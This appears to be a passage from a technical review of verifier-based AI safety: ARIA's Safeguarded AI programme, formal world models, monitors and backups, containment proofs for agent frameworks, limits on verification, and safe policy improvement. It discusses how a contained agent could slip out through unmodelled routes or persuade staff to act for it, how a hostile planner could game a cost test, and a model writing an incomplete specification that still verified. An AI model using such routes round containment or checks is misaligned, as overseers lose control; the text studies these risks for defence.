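ARIA divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. Nine British research teams had funding for the applications part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

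ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part but dropped it in November 2025, while choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop.

ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and moved that part of the programme mainly to cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's current call requires teams to work in eight-week cycles and have a separate team attack their systems.

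The programme's aim has also changed. In the original thesis, it was to build a consensus that powerful AI should only run inside gatekeepers. Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, when the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, appeared. In it, she considers timely international agreement on this restriction less likely and gives priority to making society more resilient.

The work on tools has expanded and received the £18 million from the machine-learning part. ARIA lists 22 theory projects developing formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The revised thesis still includes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but only as a later goal. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications that year.

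ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, so they are weak evidence about whether the gatekeeper could work. But ARIA has postponed the physical demonstrations that would have provided better evidence.

### Modelling the physical and social world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification needs fully specified rules, which are rarely available for the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, claims that one proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

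People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy for humans to understand. They suggest giving up some accuracy by having the world model list everything a person might do, instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to prove the plan safe in every case.

Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s can stop in one second, travelling 1 m as it brakes, and must not touch anyone while it is moving. A model that assumes people may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s doesn't have to predict where they will go. The robot is safe if it starts braking while the nearest person is more than 3 m away, since that person can cover at most 2 m before it stops. If the model also assumes people may run at 8 m/s, the distance rises to 9 m, and the robot may hardly be able to move in a busy warehouse.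 A more conservative model is easier to get right, but it rules out more plans.

Designers can apply the same idea to the comparison test by requiring a plan to do at least as well as the fallback in every model in a set. The guarantee then holds if any one of the models is right, even if nobody knows which. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50 in two models, one with a dry floor and one with a wet floor. A plan worth 0.80 on the dry floor and 0.30 on the wet floor fails, while a plan worth 0.60 on the dry floor and 0.55 on the wet floor passes.

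Comparing only the worst cases would not be enough. If the fallback were worth 0.70 on a dry floor and 0.30 on a wet one, a plan worth 0.40 on both would have the better worst case, but it would be worth 0.30 less than the fallback whenever the floor was dry.

Designers can also estimate how often their model is wrong and weaken the guarantee accordingly. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To be 99% sure over 1,000 steps, designers would need an ε of about 1 in 100,000.

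The formula depends on an accurate estimate of ε, and an estimate from ordinary use may be far too low for a planner that searches for high-scoring plans. Such a search can find errors that testers never notice, as it can with rare flaws in a proof checker, and the plans that the model scores too high may well be the ones the planner ranks highest.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict only the events its plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way in which someone might get hurt. The system's predictions may also come from a neural network that no human can audit. So the argument does not show that people could build the kind of model a verifier needs.

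They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because people can then examine and test them, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

Choosing narrow problems is a more convincing answer. Dalrymple's thesis proposes working in fields with a solid scientific consensus, good measurements and limited sensitivity to initial conditions, where the difficulty comes mainly from the number of components, as in balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. This avoids much of Dickson's objection, but it means accepting that the method doesn't yet suit a general-purpose assistant, which may have to deal with almost anything. The thesis's list of possible fields also includes weather prediction, even though weather is a standard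 example of sensitivity to initial conditions.

A narrow, verified system may also lose out commercially to a more capable system with no guarantee. The FAR.AI talk supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of formal guarantees, proposes banning artificial general intelligence unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, much as the law already requires for medicines. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage wherever it applied, but competitors elsewhere could ignore it. The revised thesis's doubts about international agreement are therefore a serious problem for this proposal.

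### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give many of the arguments against formal definitions of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. In borderline cases, people disagree about whether someone has been harmed.

Designers can substitute something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of injuries that staff report. The count may track harm well until a planner starts optimizing for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The planner could meet a limit on reported injuries by making injuries harder to report, and its proof that the plan meets the limit would still be valid.

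Designers can also try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, but even unlimited data may fit several explanations. A worker who always takes the long way round may dislike the shorter aisle or may not know that it exists. The learned preferences are also usually encoded in a neural network that is hard to audit.

Specifying a whole system is sometimes much easier than specifying its parts. Nobody has a complete formal definition of a pedestrian in a camera image, for example, but designers can require that a car never hits anyone. The car's world model then has to describe how its camera and recognition software can fail.

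Another option is to forbid more than necessary. For example, a rule that a robot may not enter an occupied aisle needs no definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences. Such a proof would be useful, but it would not show that every sequence missing from the list is harmless. Proving that would require far more knowledge of biology.

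AI systems can help people find mistakes in specifications, for example by generating situations in which two proposed versions give different results. Ammann expects this review to become more important as AI makes proofs easier to produce, because people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's programme therefore includes work on showing people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and on ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks.

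### Uncertain starting conditions and monitoring

Dickson argues that even with complete rules for the natural sciences, software would have great difficulty obtaining data about initial conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone. They propose to infer such facts from data, with generous allowance for uncertainty.

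In some systems, that uncertainty grows quickly. If an error in an object's measured position doubles every second, an error of 1 mm exceeds 1 m after 10 seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend useful predictions by only about 10 seconds.

Measuring often can help more than measuring precisely. If a robot measures the object's position every second, its proof only has to cover the time until the next measurement plus the time the fallback then needs to make the robot safe. Guarantees for such systems therefore usually cover a limited period and depend on the system staying in recoverable states, from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

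Dalrymple's gatekeeper design also monitors whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the claims that the safety proof relies on. If the data don't fit, the system can switch to its backup. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, so that the backup can still work when the main model fails.

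The backup's weaker assumptions limit what the planner can do even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the main model assumes a car can brake at 5 m/s², and the backup's model assumes only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop under the main model but 100 m under the backup's. If the planner lets the car get within 60 m of an obstacle and the monitor then detects that the brakes are weak, it may be too late to stop. The planner therefore has to keep the car 100 m away from obstacles at that speed, or test the brakes before relying on them.

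Monitoring works best when an error shows up before it does serious damage. A driver can discover faulty brakes by testing them on an empty road. But if a model wrongly classifies a new chemical as harmless, the first sign of the mistake may be people falling ill, and by then no fallback can undo the exposure. Dalrymple's conservative models and narrow domains are more important in such cases.

### Containment Verification

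A guarantee needs a much smaller world model if its specification concerns only what a piece of software allows an AI to do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves such a guarantee for PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Agent frameworks turn a language model's output into actions, like reading a file or calling another program. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier.

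The policy for PocketFlow lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list and take a limited number of steps. The proof makes no assumptions about how the AI chooses its actions. At each step, the AI may select any action that the framework's interface can express, and the framework must still obey the policy. A rejected action has no external effect, so the fallback is effectively to do nothing.

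The theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework, an abstract model that is simple enough to prove safe and a more detailed model of how the framework operates. In both, the system starts a step in some state s and receives an action a. It then emits an event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether the step is acceptable. The theorem has two assumptions:

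1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The detailed model refines the abstract one. This means that their starting states match, and that from any pair of matching states, each step of the detailed model has a counterpart in the abstract model with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies its own policy too.

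Every step of the detailed model therefore satisfies its policy, whatever the AI does. This is because any run of the detailed model starts in a state that matches the abstract model's starting state. By assumption 2, the first step then has an abstract counterpart that ends in a matching state. Repeating this argument for each later step gives a run of the abstract model with the same actions. By assumption 1, every step in that run satisfies the abstract policy, so by assumption 2, every step of the detailed run satisfies the detailed model's policy.

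Moon and Varshney checked this proof in Dafny. They also added a corollary that all external effects of the software in use comply with the policy if each one corresponds to an event in the detailed model.

The trusted base does not include the AI, but it does include:

- the policy and the definitions of which states and events match
- Dafny's verifier and compiler, which could have bugs, as Lean's kernel did
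- the code that converts the AI's output into actions and passes them to the framework
- the assumption that the modelled events cover every external effect.

The detailed model also leaves out timing, hardware faults and programs that run at the same time, so the proof does not cover problems they cause.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs in Moon and Varshney's tests. Dafny can check the proofs, but not whether a specification expresses what people want. The model that wrote the safety property normally couldn't see the framework's code, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did.

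When the researchers removed this restriction for an agent that looks up documents, the model produced a partly empty specification. The standard template had no suitable place to record some of the agent's effects, and the model left that record blank. A rule such as "every recorded search is permitted" is true if the system never records a search. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three additional quality tests. So even a small software system can have a valid proof of a specification that omits something important.

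The small world model also limits what the guarantee covers. The policy can restrict the agent to an approved email tool, but it does not check whether the emails are true or what their readers do next. An agent could use a permitted email to persuade an employee to delete files that the agent cannot delete itself. If the approved list includes a tool that can run any command, the policy restricts very little. A narrower set of tools gives a stronger guarantee but reduces what the agent can do.

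Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", which means that every external effect available to the agent must pass through the modelled interface. The corresponding premise in the suggester-verifier design is that the planner affects the world only through its proposals. The theorem does not cover an agent that can reach the network by another route or exploit a bug in the operating system. Isolation can fail in practice when developers merely assume it, as shown by the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, which were among the security incidents during testing described in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

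Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if an agent gets around the interface. But engineers audit common sandboxes rather than formally verifying them, and the operating system underneath can also have flaws. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges, went undisclosed for nearly ten years.

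## Safe plans that the verifier cannot approve

A verifier is sound if it never approves a plan that fails its test, and complete if it never refuses a plan that passes. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that refuses everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Having both is often impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that behaves exactly like some known dangerous program while letting all other programs through.

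Suggester-verifier designs give up completeness, because a refusal costs only the plan's gain over the fallback, whereas a wrong approval could destroy everything. A good plan can fail to get approval for three reasons:

- **The target theorem is true but unprovable.** By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some true sentences unproved. A stronger theory may prove the one the planner needs, but designers then have to trust more axioms.
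- **A proof exists but costs too much to find.** Giving the planner more time may help, as may using a better planner.
- **The world model is too coarse.** Suppose a robot wants to pass a packer who works behind a railing. If the model leaves out the railing and lets people walk anywhere, the plan is unsafe in the model, and no planner can prove otherwise.

The first two are hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the planner simply returns no proof.

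### Why no rulebook covers every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper uses a checkable rulebook, a finite set of rules under which every permitted program has a certificate. A certificate is evidence of any finite length that a machine can check in finite time, however long it takes to find. One example of a checkable rulebook is a proof checker for ZFC, with proofs as the certificates.

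Suppose the only rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. No checkable rulebook can permit every program that obeys this rule and no others. The argument starts from Turing's halting problem:

1. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program H existed, we could write a program G that takes a program's code and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. G then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. Given its own code, G would halt exactly when it doesn't halt.
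2. For any program M, we can build a plan that runs M internally and performs the forbidden operation only if M halts. This plan is safe exactly when M runs forever.
3. Suppose a checkable rulebook permitted exactly the safe programs. We could then run M while also trying every possible certificate for the plan. Either M would halt or a certificate would turn up, so we would always find out whether M halts.
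4. This contradicts step 1, so no such rulebook exists.

If a program breaks the rule, we can confirm it by running the program for long enough, and the number of steps until the violation serves as a certificate. But a program that has obeyed the rule for a million steps may break it on the next one.

Pérez-Acle shows that two other rules are worse in this respect, because no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that obey them or exactly those that break them. The first, a confidentiality rule, requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. If one output is shorter so far, the program may be leaking the secret or may just run more slowly with that secret. The second requires a program to answer every request eventually. A program that has answered a thousand requests may still fail to answer the next, and one that hasn't yet answered a request may still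 do so later.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, but there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a planner would have to prove the conjecture to get the program approved. Nobody knows whether that proof is hard to find or impossible in ZFC, or whether the program is unsafe.

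### A missed program about as long as the rulebook

Every sound rulebook fails to permit infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one from the rulebook's checker. The program, q, searches all possible certificates for one that would get q permitted, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one.

If q had a certificate, q would eventually find it and break the rule, so the rulebook would have permitted an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q, so q searches forever without doing any harm. It is safe but never gets permission. If the checker is n bits long, the length of q is n bits plus a fixed number of bits for the search and for access to its own code.

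Pérez-Acle built a q for each of four simple checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker approved its q, and no q performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

Anyone who believes the verifier is sound can conclude from this argument that q is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a similar result for systems that check whether programs always halt. If such a system never makes a false claim, there is a program that it can never certify as always halting, although people who trust the system can easily prove that the program does. The verifier can't use the same argument to approve q, because it would have to prove its own soundness, which Löb's theorem prevents. People can add q to the rulebook by hand, but this creates a new verifier, and the same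 argument then produces another safe program that the new verifier can't approve.

### What a time limit changes

If the rule applies only to a program's first T steps, a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it performs the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. If the checker reaches its verdict well before step T, the program has time to act on it, so either verdict is wrong.

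Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran programs for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

Real computers are finite, so in principle a checker can settle every question about them. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, or about 10^30 for 100 bits, and Pérez-Acle's worst case takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of states.

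Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about agents that combine a language model with a computer. If the agent's context, the size of its stored values and the running time of its tools are all limited, an algorithm can determine whether the agent will run a program from a recognisable list of dangerous ones. Even then, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and has no known fast solution. Removing any one of the three limits makes the problem undecidable again. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes designers' choice as a trilemma between soundness, completeness and tractability.

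A suggester-verifier design stays sound and fast by refusing any plan the planner hasn't proved safe. The proof can be much shorter than a full run. For example, if a loop doesn't contain the forbidden operation, a short proof covers a billion repetitions. But some programs may stay safe for T steps without having a short proof of it. Pérez-Acle notes that if both safe and unsafe programs always had short, quickly checked certificates, this would settle an open question in complexity theory.

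### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs it must admit from those it merely may admit. It needs a set that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. His admission theorem gives the exact conditions for this:

- A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some such set.
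- A gatekeeper that may leave programs waiting forever is possible exactly when certificates can confirm membership in some such set.

This holds because the programs that a working gatekeeper admits form a set of this kind, and a gatekeeper can use any such set as its admission rule. A gatekeeper cannot be guaranteed to admit every safe program, but it can for some simple groups, such as all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, because these are easy to recognise and obey all three rules.

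The suggester-verifier design meets this condition trivially, because its verifier doesn't have to approve any plan. Designers who want more benefit can require the verifier to approve some plans, such as every route made up of certain tested manoeuvres, as long as a program can recognise these routes and they are all safe.

However, a simple list can leave out many safe plans. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a certain type with three, four or five states, all small enough to classify exactly. A list of machines that don't contain the forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that never run, included 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, a list of machines that publish nothing included 35.3% of the compliant three-state machines and 10.9% of the compliant five-state ones.

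### How often random programs cause trouble

To see how often ordinary programs are hard to judge, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then. This test is unsound because a program can perform the operation after the test ends.

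Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, regardless of program length.

Longer tests did not remove the errors for confidentiality. At every limit from 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At the two limits he examined closely, each wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

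These tests always give a verdict, so they don't show how often a sound verifier would have to refuse. A smaller experiment, on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, is more informative. Sound methods that gave a verdict only when they had finite evidence made no errors. They settled safety for 98.2% of the programs, and confidentiality for 42.6% of those whose true confidentiality status was known.

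Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, not from typical ones. His simulations give this only limited support, because the error counts exclude any program whose true status his methods could not establish, and those probably include the hardest programs. Planners also don't write random programs. But a hostile planner gains little from a program like q, since a sound verifier won't approve it and the fallback acts instead.

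### An argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some safe behaviour is too complex for any verifier to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one string, and claims that no fixed sound verifier can certify every string that complies with the policy above a given complexity.

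The theorem behind this claim is that, for large enough n, the verifier's theory cannot prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" for any x. Suppose it could. A program could then search all proofs for one of such a statement and print its x. This program needs only a description of the theory and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, so x has complexity below n and the theory has proved a false statement.

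This proof is valid, but the claim doesn't follow from it, because a verifier has to prove only that x complies, not that x is complex. Suppose the policy requires a robot to stay below 2 m/s, and x contains a log of a million random speeds, all below 2 m/s. The log is very complex, since no program much shorter than the log can print it, but a machine can verify that it complies by reading it once.

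For some policies, such as those in Pérez-Acle's theorem, the claim is true for another reason. Only finitely many strings have complexity below a given bound, so a rulebook could list the compliant ones individually. If it could also certify every compliant string at or above that bound, it would cover all compliant strings, which is impossible for these policies.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, as in proof-carrying code. This is sensible, but it would not overcome the claimed limit, because his definition already counts a string as certifiable if any proof exists. Complexity is also a poor guide to how hard a plan is to verify, since the Goldbach program is only a few lines long.

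### Writing plans that are easy to verify

The impossibility theorems concern arbitrary programs, but a planner can choose to write plans that are easier to verify. A delivery plan need not depend on Goldbach's conjecture, and the planner can add a time limit to a long search. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that developers can build provably aligned models from a finite set of proven operations.

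A planner can also include a check that runs during the plan. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that allow or block each action just before it takes effect. A gate could let the Goldbach program run and block the forbidden operation if the program ever attempted it. The planner then only has to prove that the gate works. Under the comparison test, it must also prove that the gated plan is worth at least as much as the fallback.

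Such gates can enforce prohibitions if they can recognise a violation before it happens, but they cannot enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't undo a payment if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment would also stop programs that were going to send one.

### What refusals cost

Suppose the verifier approves a plan for 10% of a robot's decisions, and these plans gain an average of 0.20 over the fallback. In the other 90%, the robot uses its fallback and gains nothing. The overall gain is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so if the fallback is worth 0.50, the robot averages 0.52.

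The loss from refusals depends on how much the refused plans would have gained. If the planner also finds better plans in another 40% of decisions, with an average gain of 0.30, but can't prove that they are better, refusals lose 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 per decision on average. The robot then gets only a seventh of the available gain. This imbalance is plausible because plans that differ little from the fallback are often easier to compare with it but offer smaller gains.

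When the verifier approves so few plans, improving the fallback can help more than improving the planner. Doubling the approval rate to 20% would raise the robot's average to 0.54. Raising the fallback's value from 0.50 to 0.55 would raise the average to 0.565, if the same plans still passed. If waiting for the planner lowers the value of each decision by 0.02, the original gain disappears.

Designers have to measure the approval rate on the system they intend to use. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, designers may not be able to predict how the agent will perform with a gate from records of it running without one. After a refusal, a planner might switch to simpler plans that it can prove safe, or it might keep submitting the same plan.

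## Guarantees when values are estimated instead of proved

A planner that can't prove its plan is better than the fallback may still have good evidence that it is. For example, records of past deliveries can suggest that a new route is faster, even if nobody can prove it from a formal model of the warehouse. Designers who accept such evidence can approve many more plans, but the guarantee becomes weaker. The system will, with high probability, do almost as well as the fallback, rather than at least as well.

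### Testing a new policy on recorded data

In reinforcement learning, this problem is called safe policy improvement. A system has been running some policy, called the baseline, and has recorded the results. An algorithm uses the records to propose a new policy π, which replaces the baseline π_b only if

P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is a policy's expected total reward, ζ is the shortfall designers will accept, and δ is the probability of error they allow. If the new policy fails the test, the baseline stays in place as the fallback.

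If performance is measured from 0 to 1, a system that uses this test has an expected performance of at least the baseline's minus (ζ + δ), by the same argument as for false proofs. If ζ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.06. That may be acceptable for choosing advertisements, but not where a mistake could be catastrophic.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed an early version of this test and tried it on digital marketing data. The user chooses δ and a minimum performance, which can be the baseline's. The algorithm then returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found".

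To evaluate a policy that has never run, the algorithm weights each recorded run by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy turned left half the time and the new one always turns left. A run of ten left turns then gets a weight of 2^10 = 1,024, and every other ten-turn run gets 0. The estimate is correct on average, but it depends on about one run in a thousand. The amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task.

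The algorithm then calculates a lower bound on the new policy's performance. The most careful of its three methods makes no assumption about how the weighted results are distributed. In simulations with an allowed error rate of 5%, this method made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was much stricter than necessary. The other two rely on standard statistical approximations and usually give tighter bounds, but their error rate can exceed the allowed rate, δ.

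Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and save the rest for a single test of it. If they tested two candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed, the chance of a wrong approval could be as high as 2δ. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the bound. The original paper put the chance of error over k rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

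The method also assumes that the world will keep behaving as it did when the system recorded the data. If the warehouse gets a new floor, the old records may be misleading, no matter how many there are.

### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

A new policy can keep the baseline's behavior where data are scarce. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can shift the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

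For example, suppose at a junction the baseline goes left 50% of the time, right 30% and straight on 20%, and the data contain too few left turns. The new policy must still go left 50% of the time. If going right looks better than going straight on, it goes right the other 50% of the time.

An earlier result guarantees the whole policy only if every action appears at least this many times in every state:

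N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA·2^S / δ)

V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, setting V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 5% gives an N of about 8.2 million for each of the 100 square-action pairs.

In Laroche and colleagues' method, designers choose the threshold, and the policy can still improve elsewhere when some actions fall short of it. A higher threshold makes ζ smaller but leaves less of the policy free to change. The researchers also tried a looser rule that lets the new policy choose poorly known actions less often than the baseline does. This rule has no safety guarantee but was safer than the original rule in their experiments, so a method's guarantee can be a poor guide to its safety in practice.

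More recent work tries to make such guarantees more practical:

- *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to reduce the amount of data needed.
- *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learner abstain when it is unsure, and the baseline then decides. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.
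- Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, note that most existing guarantees apply to fixed datasets and environments small enough to list every state. They extend the theory to agents that learn a world model as they act, by keeping each new policy close to the current one.

The amount of data needed is still a problem. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines safe policy improvement with shields, describes the amount required for the standard guarantee as substantial.

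### Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance

A system can use estimates to approve a few actions at a time instead of approving a whole policy in advance. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* does this for systems that already have a trusted but slow solver, such as one that decides which power stations to run each hour. The solver is the fallback policy, and an untrusted planner, such as a language model, drafts several actions at once so that the system can call the solver less often.

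The method is called Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance (CGPA). A prefix is the first part of a plan, such as the first three of its four actions. At each decision, CGPA does the following:

1. The planner proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint, such as a battery's capacity.
3. From the actions before that point, the controller takes the longest prefix that passes a cost test.
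4. If no prefix passes, the solver chooses one action, which the verifier also checks.

The cost test relies on an estimate. Let C(s) be what it would cost to finish the run from state s using only the fallback, and let Ĉ(s) be a learned estimate of C(s). A prefix that costs g and leads from s to s′ passes if

g + Ĉ(s′) ≤ Ĉ(s) + τĈ(s)

The tolerance τ sets how much extra cost the designers accept. Suppose Ĉ(s) is 10 and τ is 4%, so that the limit is 10.4:

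| Prefix | Cost of the prefix | Estimated cost afterwards | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 2.0 | 8.1 | 10.1 | Passes |
| 2 actions | 4.5 | 6.1 | 10.6 | Fails |
| 3 actions | 6.0 | 4.3 | 10.3 | Passes |
| 4 actions | – | – | – | Breaks a constraint |

The controller carries out three actions. The second is expensive, perhaps because it charges the battery, but the third makes up for it.

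### How estimation error adds up

The bound on CGPA's cost comes from adding up the tests that its actions passed, much as in the exact guarantee for a whole run. Suppose first that the estimates are perfect. Each accepted prefix, or segment, then satisfies

g ≤ C(s) − C(s′) + τC(s)

When the fallback acts, its cost is C(s) − C(s′), as long as the solver follows the same policy that C measures. (The paper adds a correction term for cases where it doesn't.) Since each segment starts where the last one ended, the C terms in the middle cancel when we add everything up. This leaves C at the start of the run minus C at the end, and C at the end is zero because no costs remain. So

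total cost ≤ C(s₀) + the sum of τC(s) over all accepted segments

C(s₀) is the cost of using only the fallback. The rest therefore limits the fallback-relative regret, which is how much worse the system does than if it always used its fallback.

If each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, then in the worst case Ĉ(s) is ε too high and Ĉ(s′) is ε too low, which makes a segment look 2ε better than it is. The tolerance is also τε too large. Each accepted segment can therefore add up to (2 + τ)ε to the regret.

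This loss can occur once per segment rather than once per action, because the sum uses estimates only at the two ends of each segment. With τ = 4% and ε = 0.1, a 24-step run of single-action segments can lose up to 24 × 2.04 × 0.1 ≈ 4.9 to estimation error. With four actions per segment, the run has only six segments, and the limit is about 1.2.

Longer segments also reduce the extra cost that the tolerance allows. If the fallback's remaining cost falls evenly over the 24 steps, a 4% tolerance allows up to 50% extra cost with single-action segments, but only up to 14% with four-action segments. A hostile planner can keep the segments short by making the second action of every proposal infeasible, so designers who fear such a planner should choose a smaller tolerance.

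### Why a bad estimate cannot break a constraint

CGPA satisfies its constraints no matter how wrong Ĉ is, because the verifier doesn't use Ĉ. The paper explains why the same learned estimate shouldn't be used both to evaluate plans and to check constraints. Suppose actions that score below 10 are infeasible, and one action has a true score of 9.9. An estimate with an error of up to 0.2 might give it a score of 10.1, and the action would be accepted.

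This guarantee assumes that the verifier simulates each action correctly and that the solver can find a feasible action from any state the system reaches. The second assumption corresponds to recoverability in Simplex. To justify it, someone has to show that the verifier's constraints prevent a planner from draining the battery so far that no action could meet the next hour's demand.

The researchers tested the verifier's sensitivity to errors by adding noise to its predictions of the next state in the battery task. Even with errors of up to 20% of the state's range, the verifier accepted no infeasible actions. It rejected more proposals, and the reduction in solver calls fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. This is encouraging, but random noise is a milder test than errors that a planner has searched for.

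### Calibrating the estimate

The regret bound requires a value for ε, which CGPA obtains by conformal calibration. This method measures a model's errors on examples not used in training and uses them to predict how large its errors will be on new examples.

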